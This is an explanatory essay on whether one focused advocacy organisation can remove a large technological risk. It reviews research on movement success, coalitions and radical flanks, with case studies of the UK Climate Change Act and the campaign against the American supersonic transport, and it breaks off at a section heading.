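# Can a single focused advocacy organisation solve a large technological risk on its own?

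## What would it mean for one organisation to solve a technological risk?

A single-issue organisation campaigns on only one problem, or for only one demand. Some of these organisations aim to remove a danger that comes from a technology. Since the 1950s, campaigners have founded groups against nuclear weapons, leaded petrol, landmines and, most recently, superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. This approach is appealing because a small staff with one goal can learn its subject thoroughly, and its aim is clear to everyone.

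A large technological risk could harm people across many countries, and no single user or firm can remove it. A driver who switches to unleaded petrol still breathes everyone else's exhaust, and a company that stops making a weapon leaves the market to its competitors. Removing the risk means changing what many parties do, including some that profit from carrying on. *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process* (Andrews and Edwards, 2004) includes this conflict in its definition of an advocacy organisation as a group whose claims in the public interest would, if put into practice, clash with the interests or values of other groups.

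A single-issue organisation may work alone or join a coalition, in which separate organisations coordinate on a shared demand while keeping their own identities. The two can be hard to tell apart, as with the campaign behind the landmine treaty, a coalition that the public knew by one name. A movement includes all the groups and individuals who work toward similar goals, whether or not they coordinate. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that can make or enforce decisions, such as a ministry, a regulator, a court, a treaty body or a fund.

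Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) stress in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that campaigns do not directly control political results, because executives, legislators, administrators and judges make the decisions, each under many influences. Campaigners can persuade these decision-makers, but no number of contributors guarantees a law. The paper compares the opposite view to a group of friends buying a pizza, which arrives once everyone has chipped in.

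### Four stages from a campaign to a smaller danger

To reduce a danger, a campaign has to win attention, then get a rule adopted, obeyed and maintained. Political scientists use similar scales. *Was It Worth the Effort* (Giugni, 1998) describes one that runs from access to officials, through the agenda, policy and output, to impact. Giugni notes that most research has looked at policy and legislation. An assessment of a technological risk has to look further, because people are no safer until somebody stops using the technology or uses it differently.

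**Attention** is the stage where an organisation can do the most on its own. It can commission research, brief reporters, hold demonstrations and buy advertising. These activities aim to raise an issue's salience, which is how much attention the public and politicians give it. Salience is different from opinion. Paul Burstein, whose work Andrews and Edwards review, found that white Americans were already growing more supportive of racial equality before the civil rights movement. The movement made the subject urgent, which pushed politicians to act.

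An advocacy organisation does not fully control even the attention its issue gets. Andrews and Edwards report a study of 893 American television news stories about interest groups. Business groups mostly got on air through statements such as press releases, while citizen groups most often did so by demonstrating, and the resulting stories tended to cover the event and neglect the issue. Politicians are also selective about what they respond to. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research on AI and the US Congress in which public discussion on social media influenced legislators' attention when it concerned the economics of AI, but not when it concerned ethics.

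**A rule** may be a statute, a regulation, a court ruling or a treaty. An organisation can draft the text, lobby for it, testify, sue a government and endorse candidates, but other people do the voting, signing and judging. Andrews and Edwards conclude from studies of roll-call votes that advocacy groups play at most a modest role in how members of Congress vote, although such studies may miss earlier work that got a subject considered at all. According to Amenta and colleagues, movements rarely shift policies on military matters or policies with a great deal of money or power at stake, and several large technological risks fall into both categories.

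The gap in powers is widest in **compliance**. Campaigners can test samples, collect complaints, publish the names of violators and go to court where the law allows it. But they cannot enter a factory uninvited or fine its owner, and few could afford to pay thousands of users to switch to a substitute. Andrews and Edwards warn that poor implementation can make a law merely symbolic.

Regulators sometimes depend on public support too. Officials at the US National Air Pollution Control Administration paid for local workshops on air quality because they wanted a public that would back tougher enforcement. Andrews and Edwards also cite a comparison between groups fighting toxic pollution, which gained considerable leverage by taking part in local regulatory bodies, and the antinuclear movement, which pursued one overarching goal. Enforcement consists largely of meetings about permits and thresholds,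 where a group with a single large demand may have little to offer.

**Upkeep** means keeping the rule in force and up to date with the technology. Governments repeal laws and cut inspectors' budgets, and manufacturers release products that the old wording doesn't cover. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt contrast two kinds of American reform. Airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide set off changes that protected them against strong early opposition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous at the time, was gradually undone. An organisation can watch for this and warn others, but it needs a funded regulator, a willing court or an industry that has already invested in the alternative. Its best argument for donations also weakens once the law passes.

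An organisation can win a ban on a dangerous technology without reducing the harm from that technology. Suppose a group called Clean Bench forms to end the use of a solvent that damages the nerves of people who breathe it. Workshops in dozens of countries use the solvent to degrease metal. The group publishes blood tests, a newspaper takes up the story, and after four years one country's parliament bans the solvent by its chemical name. Manufacturers switch to a closely related compound that is equally toxic and not covered by the ban. The ministry hires no inspectors, so smaller workshops use up their stock of the old solvent and then import more. Ten years later, Clean Bench has its national ban, but the workers' blood tests are the same as at the start, and nothing has changed in the other countries.

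### Policy windows

Many demands go nowhere for decades and then become law within months. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described three largely independent streams in politics: problems that compete for attention, proposals that experts and officials develop, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. The streams can come together during a short period called a policy window, often after an accident or a change of government. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the people who join the streams as policy entrepreneurs, who put a great deal of time, energy and resources into connecting their preferred solution to a current problem.

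Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, so a usable solution may have to exist before a window for policy change opens. They add that most windows close unused. If an organisation spends ten years refining a draft treaty nobody wants, no one can tell during that time whether it is wasting its money or will be the only one with a text ready when a disaster comes.

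Thomas Birkland, as Signé summarises him, found that a disaster's effect on policy depends on the field in which it occurs. It is more likely to open a window for change if the public already cares, the causes and harms are clear, and organised groups are ready to use it. Signé also describes a later refinement of Kingdon's theory that separates an agenda window, which yields a proposal, from a decision window, in which vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal becomes policy, so a campaign can succeed in one and fail in the other.

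DeLeo and colleagues found 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the theory, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. Such loose definitions make the theory weaker for judging campaigns, because it is easy to look back at any successful law and find that a window was open. A campaigner who says a window is open now is making a much riskier claim, and ought to say what would count against it.

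### Three readings of "on its own"

Taken literally, "on its own" means that the organisation was the only cause. To support that, a historian would have to show that allies, officials, scientists, rivals and events contributed nothing. A result that includes a law can't meet that standard, because legislators had to vote for it. Teles and Schmitt say that no successful advocacy effort is the result of any one organisation or initiative.

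The closest thing to a counterexample may be the Brent Spar affair of 1995. Shell planned to dispose of a disused oil installation in the North Sea, and the environmental organisation Greenpeace called a boycott. Drivers avoided Shell's stations, particularly in Germany, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni treats this as a boycott by a single organisation with a quick and visible result, but does not rule out that someone else, such as a politician, caused Shell to change course. The boycott also depended on the drivers, and it concerned one company's decision about one installation, which is far less than removing a technology from the world.

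On a weaker reading, an organisation solved the risk if the result would not have come without it. An organisation can pass this test and still share the credit, since a ministry, a chemist and a change of government may all have been equally indispensable. The evidence has to come from comparing places where the group was active with similar places where it was absent, and from documents such as memoirs, testimony and drafts. For a convincing historical case, Amenta and colleagues ask for proof that the campaign changed at least one of leaders' plans, the content of proposals, the votes of key legislators, or the speed or nature of implementation.

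If a second group was ready to do the same work, neither group was indispensable, even though the work was. Timing matters too, because a solution that "would have happened anyway" would often have come later, and a poison or weapon can do most of its harm during a delay of, say, eight years.

On the most modest reading, the organisation is one contributor among several. It needs only to have had some real, traceable influence, such as a clause that came from its draft or a vote that its members changed. There is plenty of evidence for this kind of influence. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, covering 54 movements or movement organisations, and 50 of the 54 showed at least one positive effect on a political outcome. In 47 of those 50, the size of the effect depended on something else, most often which party was in power. This supports the claim that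 such groups contribute, but falls far short of showing that any one group was necessary, let alone sufficient.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Several causes usually act at once, and some have nothing to do with the campaign. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose scheme Giugni reproduces, drew three overlapping circles for a movement's demands, the effects of its actions, and the effects of outside events. Where only the first and third overlap, campaigners get what they asked for but had no part in bringing it about. Amenta and colleagues cite an example from research on the US Labor Department's affirmative action rules. Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited from the rules, although the organisations representing them had made little effort to win the rules. White ethnic groups sought the same benefits and failed.

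Teles and Schmitt compare two long, well-funded American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on carbon emissions. The health campaigners had spent decades on research, coalition-building and local organising. The climate campaigners had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of environmental groups behind one policy, and substantial support from large businesses. In 2010 Congress passed health reform, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. A historian who studied only the health campaign would probably have credited its success to its tactics, many of which the climate campaign had also used.

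Much of the record also comes from people with a stake in it. According to Teles and Schmitt, many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind the same law, and they have donors to convince. Giugni attributes part of scholars' eagerness to explain success and failure to the activist past of many researchers and their sympathy with the movements they study. A review of lobbying research quoted by Andrews and Edwards found that interest groups had low to moderate success in influencing Congress, and remarked that non-academic, narrative case studies tend to depict them as far more influential. Influence is harder to judge for a single organisation than for a movement, because most political outcomes reflect the cumulative work of many organisations, along with public opinion, opponents and the design of the political system.

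Finally, historians are more likely to study famous victories than forgotten failures. Amenta and colleagues counted 54 cases, of which 22 concerned the African American civil rights movement or feminism. Those two movements and labour were all among the four that *The New York Times* covered most in the twentieth century, and only 3 of the 24 analyses of them found weak influence or none. For all the other movements, 13 of 30 analyses found influence that was weak, absent or negative. Even those other movements were prominent enough for someone to study. William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups is one of the few that started from a representative sample. A group that campaigned against a hazard for years and closed without winning a law will hardly ever appear in the evidence, and nobody knows how many such groups there have been.

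## Do narrow groups or broad coalitions win more often?

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson tested a view then common among political scientists, that the American political system was open to any group prepared to organise and bargain. He randomly selected 53 of the hundreds of groups that had challenged the existing order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. A large share of the 53 were trade unions. He then compared the groups' demands, internal organisation and tactics with what became of them.

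Gamson used two measures of success. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It won new advantages if the people it represented gained what they wanted during or after the campaign. A union that gains recognition and a pay rise has both. Gamson called it preemption when an employer raises wages but refuses to meet the union, and co-optation when the employer meets the union but concedes nothing. He classed groups that won neither acceptance nor new advantages as collapsed. For a technological danger, new advantages matter far more than acceptance, since a ministry can consult campaigners without doing anything about the technology.

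*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 49% of the groups studied won most or all of the advantages they sought. Single-issue groups did better than groups with several issues, and groups that didn't want to remove or replace their opponents did better than those that did. For example, labour organisations that asked employers for concessions had some success, while early ones that wanted workers to take over the companies failed, as did revolutionary groups that wanted to replace the government.

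*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994), a longer review than the 1998 one, lists other traits of the groups that succeeded in Gamson's study. They tended to be centralised and bureaucratic, avoid splitting into factions, and offer benefits that only members could get. Groups that used violence succeeded more often, and groups that suffered it succeeded less often.

Gamson mostly compared one trait at a time with the outcome, and the traits overlap, so his results are weaker evidence for a small organisation with one demand and a firm hierarchy than they first appear. For example, a league that wants better roads has one demand and doesn't threaten anyone's existence, while a revolutionary party has a long programme and wants to remove the government. If the league wins and the party loses, we can't tell from a simple table whether the number of demands or the threat to the opponent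 made the difference.

### Later analyses of the same 53 groups

Gamson printed his full data in the book, so other researchers could check the results with better methods. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used statistical techniques that weigh several traits against each other. By Giugni's account, they found that success went with the following, in descending order of importance:

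1. having no aim of displacing the opponent
2. the number of alliances
3. the absence of factions
4. specific and limited goals
5. willingness to use sanctions against the opponent

A narrow aim still helped, but it mattered less than alliances. Steedly and Foley concluded that groups with many strong alliances tended to do better than groups that fought alone. This suggests that an organisation doesn't have to choose between focus and breadth. It can make one limited demand and have dozens of allies who support it, and in these data that looks like the best position.

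The models accounted for most of the variation in success among the groups. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 53 cases and a long list of traits to choose from, a flexible enough model will also fit some chance variation.

In 1981, John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross examined whether a protest group's success depended most on the group itself, on third parties that supported or repressed it, or on the wider situation. They found that the group's own features mattered most, above all its beliefs and goals, followed by its organisation. This supports Gamson's general approach but fits poorly with the high rank that Steedly and Foley gave to allies.

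In 1992 Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof ran the analysis on three versions of the data: the original, one with corrections an earlier critic had proposed, and one with their own corrections. The two traits that stood out as helping groups win new advantages were not trying to displace the opponent and not splitting into factions. Focusing on a single issue was not among them. Fuller suggests that splitting hurts groups because factions compete for the same resources and spend their time fighting each other.

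That earlier critic was Jack Goldstone, whose 1980 reanalysis was the most damaging. Goldstone disputed how Gamson had classified some groups and their results, and found that neither organisation nor tactics affected success. If good organisation helps, well-organised groups should win sooner, but Goldstone found that the timing of success didn't depend on organisation or tactics either. He argued that large national crises mattered far more. He and Gamson debated this in print, mostly over method. Gamson's own results had also suggested that political crises had an effect, so the two disagreed less about crises than about whether anything else mattered.

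The evidence therefore only partly supports the advantage of a narrow aim. The advantage appears in Gamson's tables, and one of the four reanalyses still finds it moderately important. There is stronger evidence that a group should avoid splitting and should not try to remove its opponent. If Goldstone is right, none of this evidence counts for much.

Giugni reports an objection from the sociologist Morris Zelditch that the 53 groups were not independent of one another, because one group's success could depend on what happened to another. This matters especially for single-issue organisations, because a small group asking for an eight-hour day could have got it thanks to a much larger labour movement. A study that counts each group separately would then record the result as a success for a narrow group.

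People also confuse two meanings of "narrow", making few demands and making small ones. FutureEd's *Science of Advocacy* (2019), a guide for campaigners drawn from interviews and academic research, warns that modest policy changes are the hardest to secure. It compares them to pushing an object an inch across a table, which is hard because the force needed to start it moving is usually enough to send it a foot. If so, a group gains little by shrinking its demand to make it easier to grant. The guide's claim concerns ordinary policy, where the alternative to a large reform is often no reform. It gives no reason to think that the largest demands, such as a worldwide ban, are easier to win than medium-sized ones.

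More recent evidence on focus comes mostly from opinion. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) surveyed 120 academics in sociology, political science and related fields. They rated infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most serious internal threats to a movement, which fits Gamson's findings. They rated the ability to mobilise and grow quickly after outside events as the most important organisational feature, and decentralised decision-making as the least. The respondents know this literature, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. One of the respondents, James Hamilton of the University of Georgia, rated all six intermediate goals on a list "moderately important", explaining that movements depend so heavily on context that no general ranking makes sense.

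### What happens when groups lobby together

Lobbying researchers usually study groups that are already organised, and examine whether they do better by joining forces. Estimates of how many lobbying actors in the United States work in coalitions range from 7% to 90%, depending largely on what counts as a coalition. The low figure covers formal alliances on a particular issue, while the high one covers any organisation that says it uses coalitions to gain influence.

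Lobbyists rank working in coalitions among their most effective tactics, but early studies did not support this view. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) cites two, by Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner in 2004 and by Donald Haider-Markel in 2006, in which working in a coalition had either no relationship with success or a negative one.

These results could arise even if coalitions improve their members' chances, because groups may form coalitions mostly for fights that are hard to win. Building one takes months of meetings and concessions, so an organisation that expects an easy win has little reason to do it. The same problem affects nearly every study in this field, since researchers cannot assign lobbyists to coalitions at random.

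Later researchers asked which coalitions succeed, and under what conditions. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It measured whether each coalition got the policy it wanted and how diverse its members were. For example, a coalition of a business association, a trade union and a charity is more diverse than one of six environmental charities.

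More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on salient issues, while uniform coalitions did better on less salient ones. Junk measures salience by how much attention an issue attracts among lobbyists, which will often, though not always, match its prominence with the public.

Junk offers two reasons for the reversal. When many organisations are watching an issue, politicians worry more about the trouble a narrowly supported decision could cause, so the backing of a broad alliance is valuable to them. Strong competition from outside also gives members of an awkward alliance a reason to overcome their differences and do their share of the work. On an obscure issue, neither pressure exists, and the partners still have to spend time agreeing on a text.

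Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied a different stage of policymaking. After the US Congress passes a law, federal agencies usually write the detailed rules. They publish a draft, invite comments from anyone, and then issue a final version. Dwidar collected joint comments from groups of organisations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015, and tested whether the agencies adopted their recommendations.

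Agencies favoured coalitions that brought together different kinds of organisation, and larger and richer coalitions had more influence. Agencies did not favour coalitions for being bipartisan or dominated by business interests. However, Dodyk cites later papers by Dwidar as showing that partisan variety also helps, so the effect of partisan variety is unsettled.

Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence when the policy was less salient. This and Junk's result can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Junk compared mixed coalitions with uniform ones, whereas Dwidar's finding on salience concerns how much influence coalitions had overall. The two studies also involve different decision-makers. An agency official drafting a technical standard needs workable detail more than protection from voters, and has more discretion when few people are paying attention.

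California's legislature keeps unusually good records because committee staff list every organisation that writes in for or against a bill. Records of 33,176 bills from 1997 to 2018 show that bills with more supporters, and more varied ones, were more likely to pass both chambers. Each supporter above the average raised the odds of passage by 1% to 3%. Moving from supporters of a single type to an even mix raised the odds by roughly 20% to 25%. But very large and very mixed coalitions gained less than the two effects combined would suggest. For groups that represented racial minorities, a large and varied coalition helped only when its members had a history of working together.

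These figures count everyone on the same side of a bill as a coalition, even organisations that never spoke to each other. They may therefore partly reflect the bill's popularity, which attracts many kinds of supporter and makes legislators more likely to pass it. Popularity doesn't explain the result on shared history as easily. That result suggests that an organisation can't sign up a hundred others in the month before a vote and expect the same benefit as from years of cooperation.

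### What a mixed coalition signals, and what it costs

Legislators vote on far more subjects than they can study. When a farmers' union and a conservation charity back the same bill, a legislator learns that two groups with different interests both accept its terms, and that fewer voters are likely to object. This signal is believable because persuading a traditional opponent takes effort and usually concessions, whereas almost any organisation can find allies that already agree with it. The partners also have different contacts, so together they can reach legislators whom any one of them would struggle to meet.

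Coalitions can create problems for their members. Junk mentions that it is difficult to get everyone to contribute, and that a group's reputation may suffer when its supporters see it beside a partner they dislike. Each new partner may also want a clause removed from the proposed policy. In Dodyk's mathematical model of two lobby groups and a policymaker, groups with similar aims can adopt the preferred proposal of whichever one suggested the alliance. As their aims move further apart, they have to settle on a more moderate proposal, and past a certain distance no shared proposal is worth the effort to both.

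Dodyk's main result goes against the usual view that coalitions help politicians learn. In the model, the policymaker wants a policy that works, and the groups want their proposal adopted. Nobody knows in advance whether a proposal works. Each group can pay for a test and then show the policymaker the result or withhold it, but it can't forge one.

Dodyk illustrates the model with a proposal that has a 25% chance of working before any test. One favourable test raises the chance to 60%, two raise it to about 87%, and one favourable and one unfavourable test leave it at about 33%. Suppose the policymaker will abandon the present policy only for something with at least an 80% chance of working. One group's evidence is not enough, so the two groups must combine their tests, and the policymaker ends up better informed than if they had stayed apart.

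Now suppose the policymaker will adopt any proposal with more than a 45% chance of working. One group runs a test and gets a bad result, so its partner runs another and gets a good one. The coalition shows the policymaker only the good result. The policymaker can't tell whether there was a second test, but even allowing for one, a proposal with one good result has about a 51% chance of working, so the policymaker adopts it. If the policymaker had seen both results, the chance would have been 33% and they would have rejected the proposal. Rival groups, each promoting its own proposal, would have had a stronger reason to show their evidence.

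This result is theoretical and does not show how often real coalitions behave this way. It does identify a danger for campaigns against technologies, which rely heavily on scientific evidence. If every laboratory and charity with expertise on a hazard joins one alliance with an agreed message, there may be no independent critic left to tell officials that a particular remedy does not work.

### When one group is more radical than the others

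Even an organisation that refuses to join a coalition shares its cause with other groups, and the public may judge it partly by their behaviour. Sociologists call the effect of radical groups on moderate ones the radical flank effect. A radical group might make a moderate one look reasonable, or it might discredit everyone who wants the same thing.

The best-known historical case, which Fuller describes, comes from the sociologist Herbert Haines's work on the American civil rights movement. In the 1950s, white authorities in the Deep South considered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) too radical to tolerate. In the early 1960s, groups that used sit-ins and other direct action became prominent, and the NAACP suddenly looked moderate. Contributions to it rose tenfold over the next several years, and its own goals became more radical too. Haines's explanation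 is plausible, but the country was paying more attention to civil rights in those years, so donations would probably have risen somewhat without the sit-ins.

Experiments can separate these causes. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement, a moderate group whose description never changed and another group that was more radical in some versions than in others. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderate group looked less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

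A real protest in Britain gave a similar result. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic for several days on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) compared survey answers from the same roughly 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental organisation, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have moved towards Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events that month could account for some of the rise.

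Radical action often harms the group that takes it. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in 2020 that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the protesters who used them. Passing a law also takes much more than a more favourable view of Friends of the Earth. In *What makes a protest movement successful*, Ozden and Glover reviewed the research for Social Change Lab, which studies protest. They judged the evidence for nonviolence and large numbers to be stronger than the evidence that a nonviolent radical flank helps a movement.

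Which tactics work seems to depend largely on context. In the Apollo Surveys poll, 69% of the academics thought disruptive tactics were effective for causes with high public awareness and support, and 30% thought so for causes with high awareness but low support. Fuller describes research by Daniel Cress and David Snow on American organisations of homeless people. Some succeeded through disruption with the help of allies on the city council, while others succeeded through quieter methods in cities that already had an agency responsible for homelessness. The choice of tactics made no difference for organisations that had both the allies and the agency.

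Fuller also points to the division of labour within the civil rights movement. The NAACP won legal battles, while student activists took the risk of sit-ins and a multiracial group organised the Freedom Rides against segregation on interstate buses. She thinks it unlikely that any of them could have achieved as much alone. Each could specialise because others were doing the rest, which supports having focused groups but is also a reason to doubt that one would be enough.

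### The Big Ask and the UK Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth had earlier run its own campaign that combined almost all the factors in this research: one organisation behind a single demand, a broad coalition, and an issue that was rapidly gaining public attention. In 2005 its branch for England, Wales and Northern Ireland launched the Big Ask, which called for a law requiring the government to cut the country's carbon dioxide emissions by 3% every year. Britain already had emissions targets, but governments could miss them without breaking the law.

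The organisation first drafted a bill, which the MPs Michael Meacher (Labour), John Gummer (Conservative) and Norman Baker (Liberal Democrat) presented to Parliament in July 2005. Supporters then wrote to and visited their own MPs, asking them to sign a parliamentary motion in favour of the bill, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed. Such motions are not binding and hardly ever lead to a debate, but they show how many MPs, by name, are willing to support an idea in public. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has since recruited lawmakers in a similar way.

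Friends of the Earth also belonged to Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition founded in 2005 that grew to more than 100 organisations, including aid charities, churches and the Women's Institute. Local members of these groups could approach an MP who might have ignored an environmental campaigner. The campaign had a single specific demand and the support of very different groups, which is close to the approach Junk's findings suggest for a salient issue.

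None of this obliged the government to act, and for more than a year it didn't. In December 2005 David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives, then in opposition, and made the environment central to his attempt to change the party's image. In September 2006 he appeared with Friends of the Earth to call for a climate change bill. The next month a review for the Treasury by the economist Nicholas Stern concluded that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. The Labour government announced its own bill in November. Bryony Worthington, who had worked on the campaign at Friends of the Earth, was in the team of officials that drafted it. The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, with only a handful of MPs opposed.

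The Act set five-year limits, known as carbon budgets, rather than the annual 3% cuts. It also created an independent committee to advise on the budgets and report on progress. The government had first proposed a 60% cut by 2050, but raised this to 80% after advice from the new committee and further campaigning.

Friends of the Earth's contribution is fairly clear. It proposed a binding law when ministers were content with targets, it had a text ready before the opportunity arrived, and one of its former campaigners helped write the final version. Someone else might eventually have proposed a climate law, but no other group was obviously about to do so in 2005. The coalition probably accounts for some of the signatures and their spread across parties, but its contribution is harder to isolate because the campaign never ran without it.

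The timing suggests that party competition led the government to support the bill. A majority of MPs could sign a motion without changing the position of the government, which controls most of the parliamentary timetable. Once the opposition had adopted the demand, ministers risked looking weak on a popular subject if they resisted. This is consistent with research by Giugni in which protest influenced policy when it had political allies and favourable public opinion. The American cap-and-trade campaign, which failed in 2010, had no similar party competition to help it.

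So Friends of the Earth may well have been necessary for that law, but it was clearly not sufficient. Cross-party support has also weakened since the near-unanimous vote. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party returned to power.

### Do these findings apply to large technological risks?

The research mostly covers ordinary laws and regulations, within one country at a time. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb limits his theory of how movements succeed to domestic politics in Western industrialised democracies, and treats their influence on international organisations and treaties as a separate subject. Most large technological risks cross national borders. The winning side in a national parliament can impose a law on the losers, but a state can decline to sign a treaty it dislikes, however many other states support it. A broad coalition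 in London or Washington may have no influence on a government elsewhere.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. Kolb compares two studies of how the civil rights movement affected equal employment laws. Paul Burstein counted bill sponsors and found that protest had no influence, while Wayne Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found that it had a strong influence. The lobbying studies measure only whether coalitions got the policy they wanted.

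Some of the findings should apply to technological risks. Whatever the technology, someone has to write thresholds, testing methods and exemptions, usually with little public attention. The agencies Dwidar studied did this kind of work, and they responded to varied, well-resourced coalitions. A single-issue organisation that has got its law passed would do well to bring engineers, doctors and perhaps some of the affected companies into that process, even if it passed the law without them.

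Gamson's finding that groups seeking to displace their opponents usually lost is more worrying for campaigners. A ban on one product need not threaten a chemical company's existence, because the company can sell another. For a firm whose whole business is the dangerous technology, a ban comes much closer to displacement. This is only an analogy, since Gamson's sample ends in 1945 and no group in it faced quite this situation. But it suggests that a substitute existing firms can profit from may help a campaign more than adding many allies would.

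The effect of compromise also depends on the risk. Friends of the Earth could accept five-year budgets in place of annual cuts because each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided does some good, so even a weaker law was worth having. If a single use of a weapon or technology could do catastrophic harm, an exemption that brings in one more partner might leave most of the danger in place. A campaign against such a technology has to find partners who accept nearly all of its demand, which is harder the more varied those partners need to be.

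## Can a small group stop a technology before it is in use?

Most campaigns against a dangerous technology begin after companies have started to sell it, when a ban would mean lost jobs and profits. A few begin earlier, including two that started with very few people. Between 1967 and 1971, American campaigners helped to stop a supersonic airliner before one had flown. Since 2024, a group of biologists has been trying to prevent anyone from creating "mirror life", a hypothetical kind of organism that could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

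### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), a passenger plane that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France had agreed in 1962 to build one, Concorde, and Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six Concordes. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes officials who feared losing prestige and a leading export industry to foreign rivals. They went ahead even though the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found no economic justification for the plane. Kennedy told Congress that the government could redirect or end the project if engineers couldn't solve the technical problems, if the plane couldn't pay its way, or if its sonic boom disturbed the public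 too much.

A sonic boom is the shock wave from an aircraft flying faster than sound, which people on the ground hear as a sudden bang. The aircraft produces it the whole time it flies that fast, so a supersonic flight across the United States would have disturbed people along a strip about 50 miles wide.

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw the project, tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. The booms raised the air pressure on the ground by an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Boeing's later design would have raised it by about 2 pounds at cruising speed and 3.5 while accelerating.

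### From one engineer to a national coalition

Until about 1966, opposition to the plane came largely from one man, the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg. *The Great Boomdoggle*, by the historian David Suisman, treats this as the first of three phases. Lundberg had the technical knowledge to dispute official estimates, but he had no American organisation behind him, and Congress kept paying for the plane. His main contribution was an argument that others could use. One was William Shurcliff, a physicist at an electron accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who told The Harvard Crimson in 1967 that he had "practically memorized" one of Lundberg's articles.

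Shurcliff hoped someone else would start a group that he could simply join and give money to, but nobody did. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which was free to join. It had nine members in its first months, 1,250 in 39 states by the autumn, and eventually about 4,000.

Shurcliff ran the League from home in the evenings and at weekends. His press releases went to about 200 newspapers, and in 1967 and 1968 an average of five papers a day used them. He drew maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes. When the transportation secretary suggested flying the planes slowly over the crowded eastern states and speeding up west of Chicago, Shurcliff wrote to western politicians that nobody seemed to care much about westerners' peace and quiet.

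He also compiled a handbook on the SST, which came out as a paperback in 1970 and sold more than 100,000 copies. The League bought another 10,000 at sixteen cents each and posted them to members of Congress, airline officials and others. Money was rarely a problem. Shurcliff and a few other opponents spent $7,000 on two newspaper advertisements, which drew an anonymous gift of $10,000. When the League mentioned at the bottom of a newsletter that it needed money, readers usually sent about as much again.

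The League made the sonic boom a public grievance, but for two years this hardly affected votes in Congress. In 1967 only six senators had clearly expressed support for the League. Nineteen voted against the SST's funding that year, and Warren Magnuson, a senator from Boeing's home state of Washington, boasted that he could have won half of them over if he had needed their votes. Congress approved the funding by a similar margin in 1969.

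President Richard Nixon had commissioned two reviews of the project that year. A panel of officials found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider the booms intolerable. A group of technical experts, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government end its support. Nixon continued the project anyway, but his transportation secretary promised that the plane would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States.

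The third phase began in early 1970, when a wealthy schoolteacher approached Senator Edmund Muskie's staff and offered to pay for a campaign against the plane. They passed the offer to Laurence Moss, an engineer who had become disenchanted with the SST while working at the Department of Transportation. Moss used the money to bring the opposing groups together as the Coalition Against the SST. The League then provided a substantial share of its funds.

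The Coalition added organised lobbying in Washington. It helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the plane. The Department of Transportation had sent every congressional office a map showing how much money its state could expect from SST subcontracts. The Coalition replied with a map by the economist George Eads showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

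In May 1970 the House of Representatives approved the next round of funding by only 176 to 172. The plane became an issue in that autumn's elections, and on 3 December the Senate rejected the funding by 52 to 41. The two chambers compromised by paying for the project until March 1971 and then voting on it separately. That month the House voted to end the funding by a margin of about a dozen votes, and the Senate did the same by 51 to 46. By then the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on the project.

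### Why Congress changed its mind

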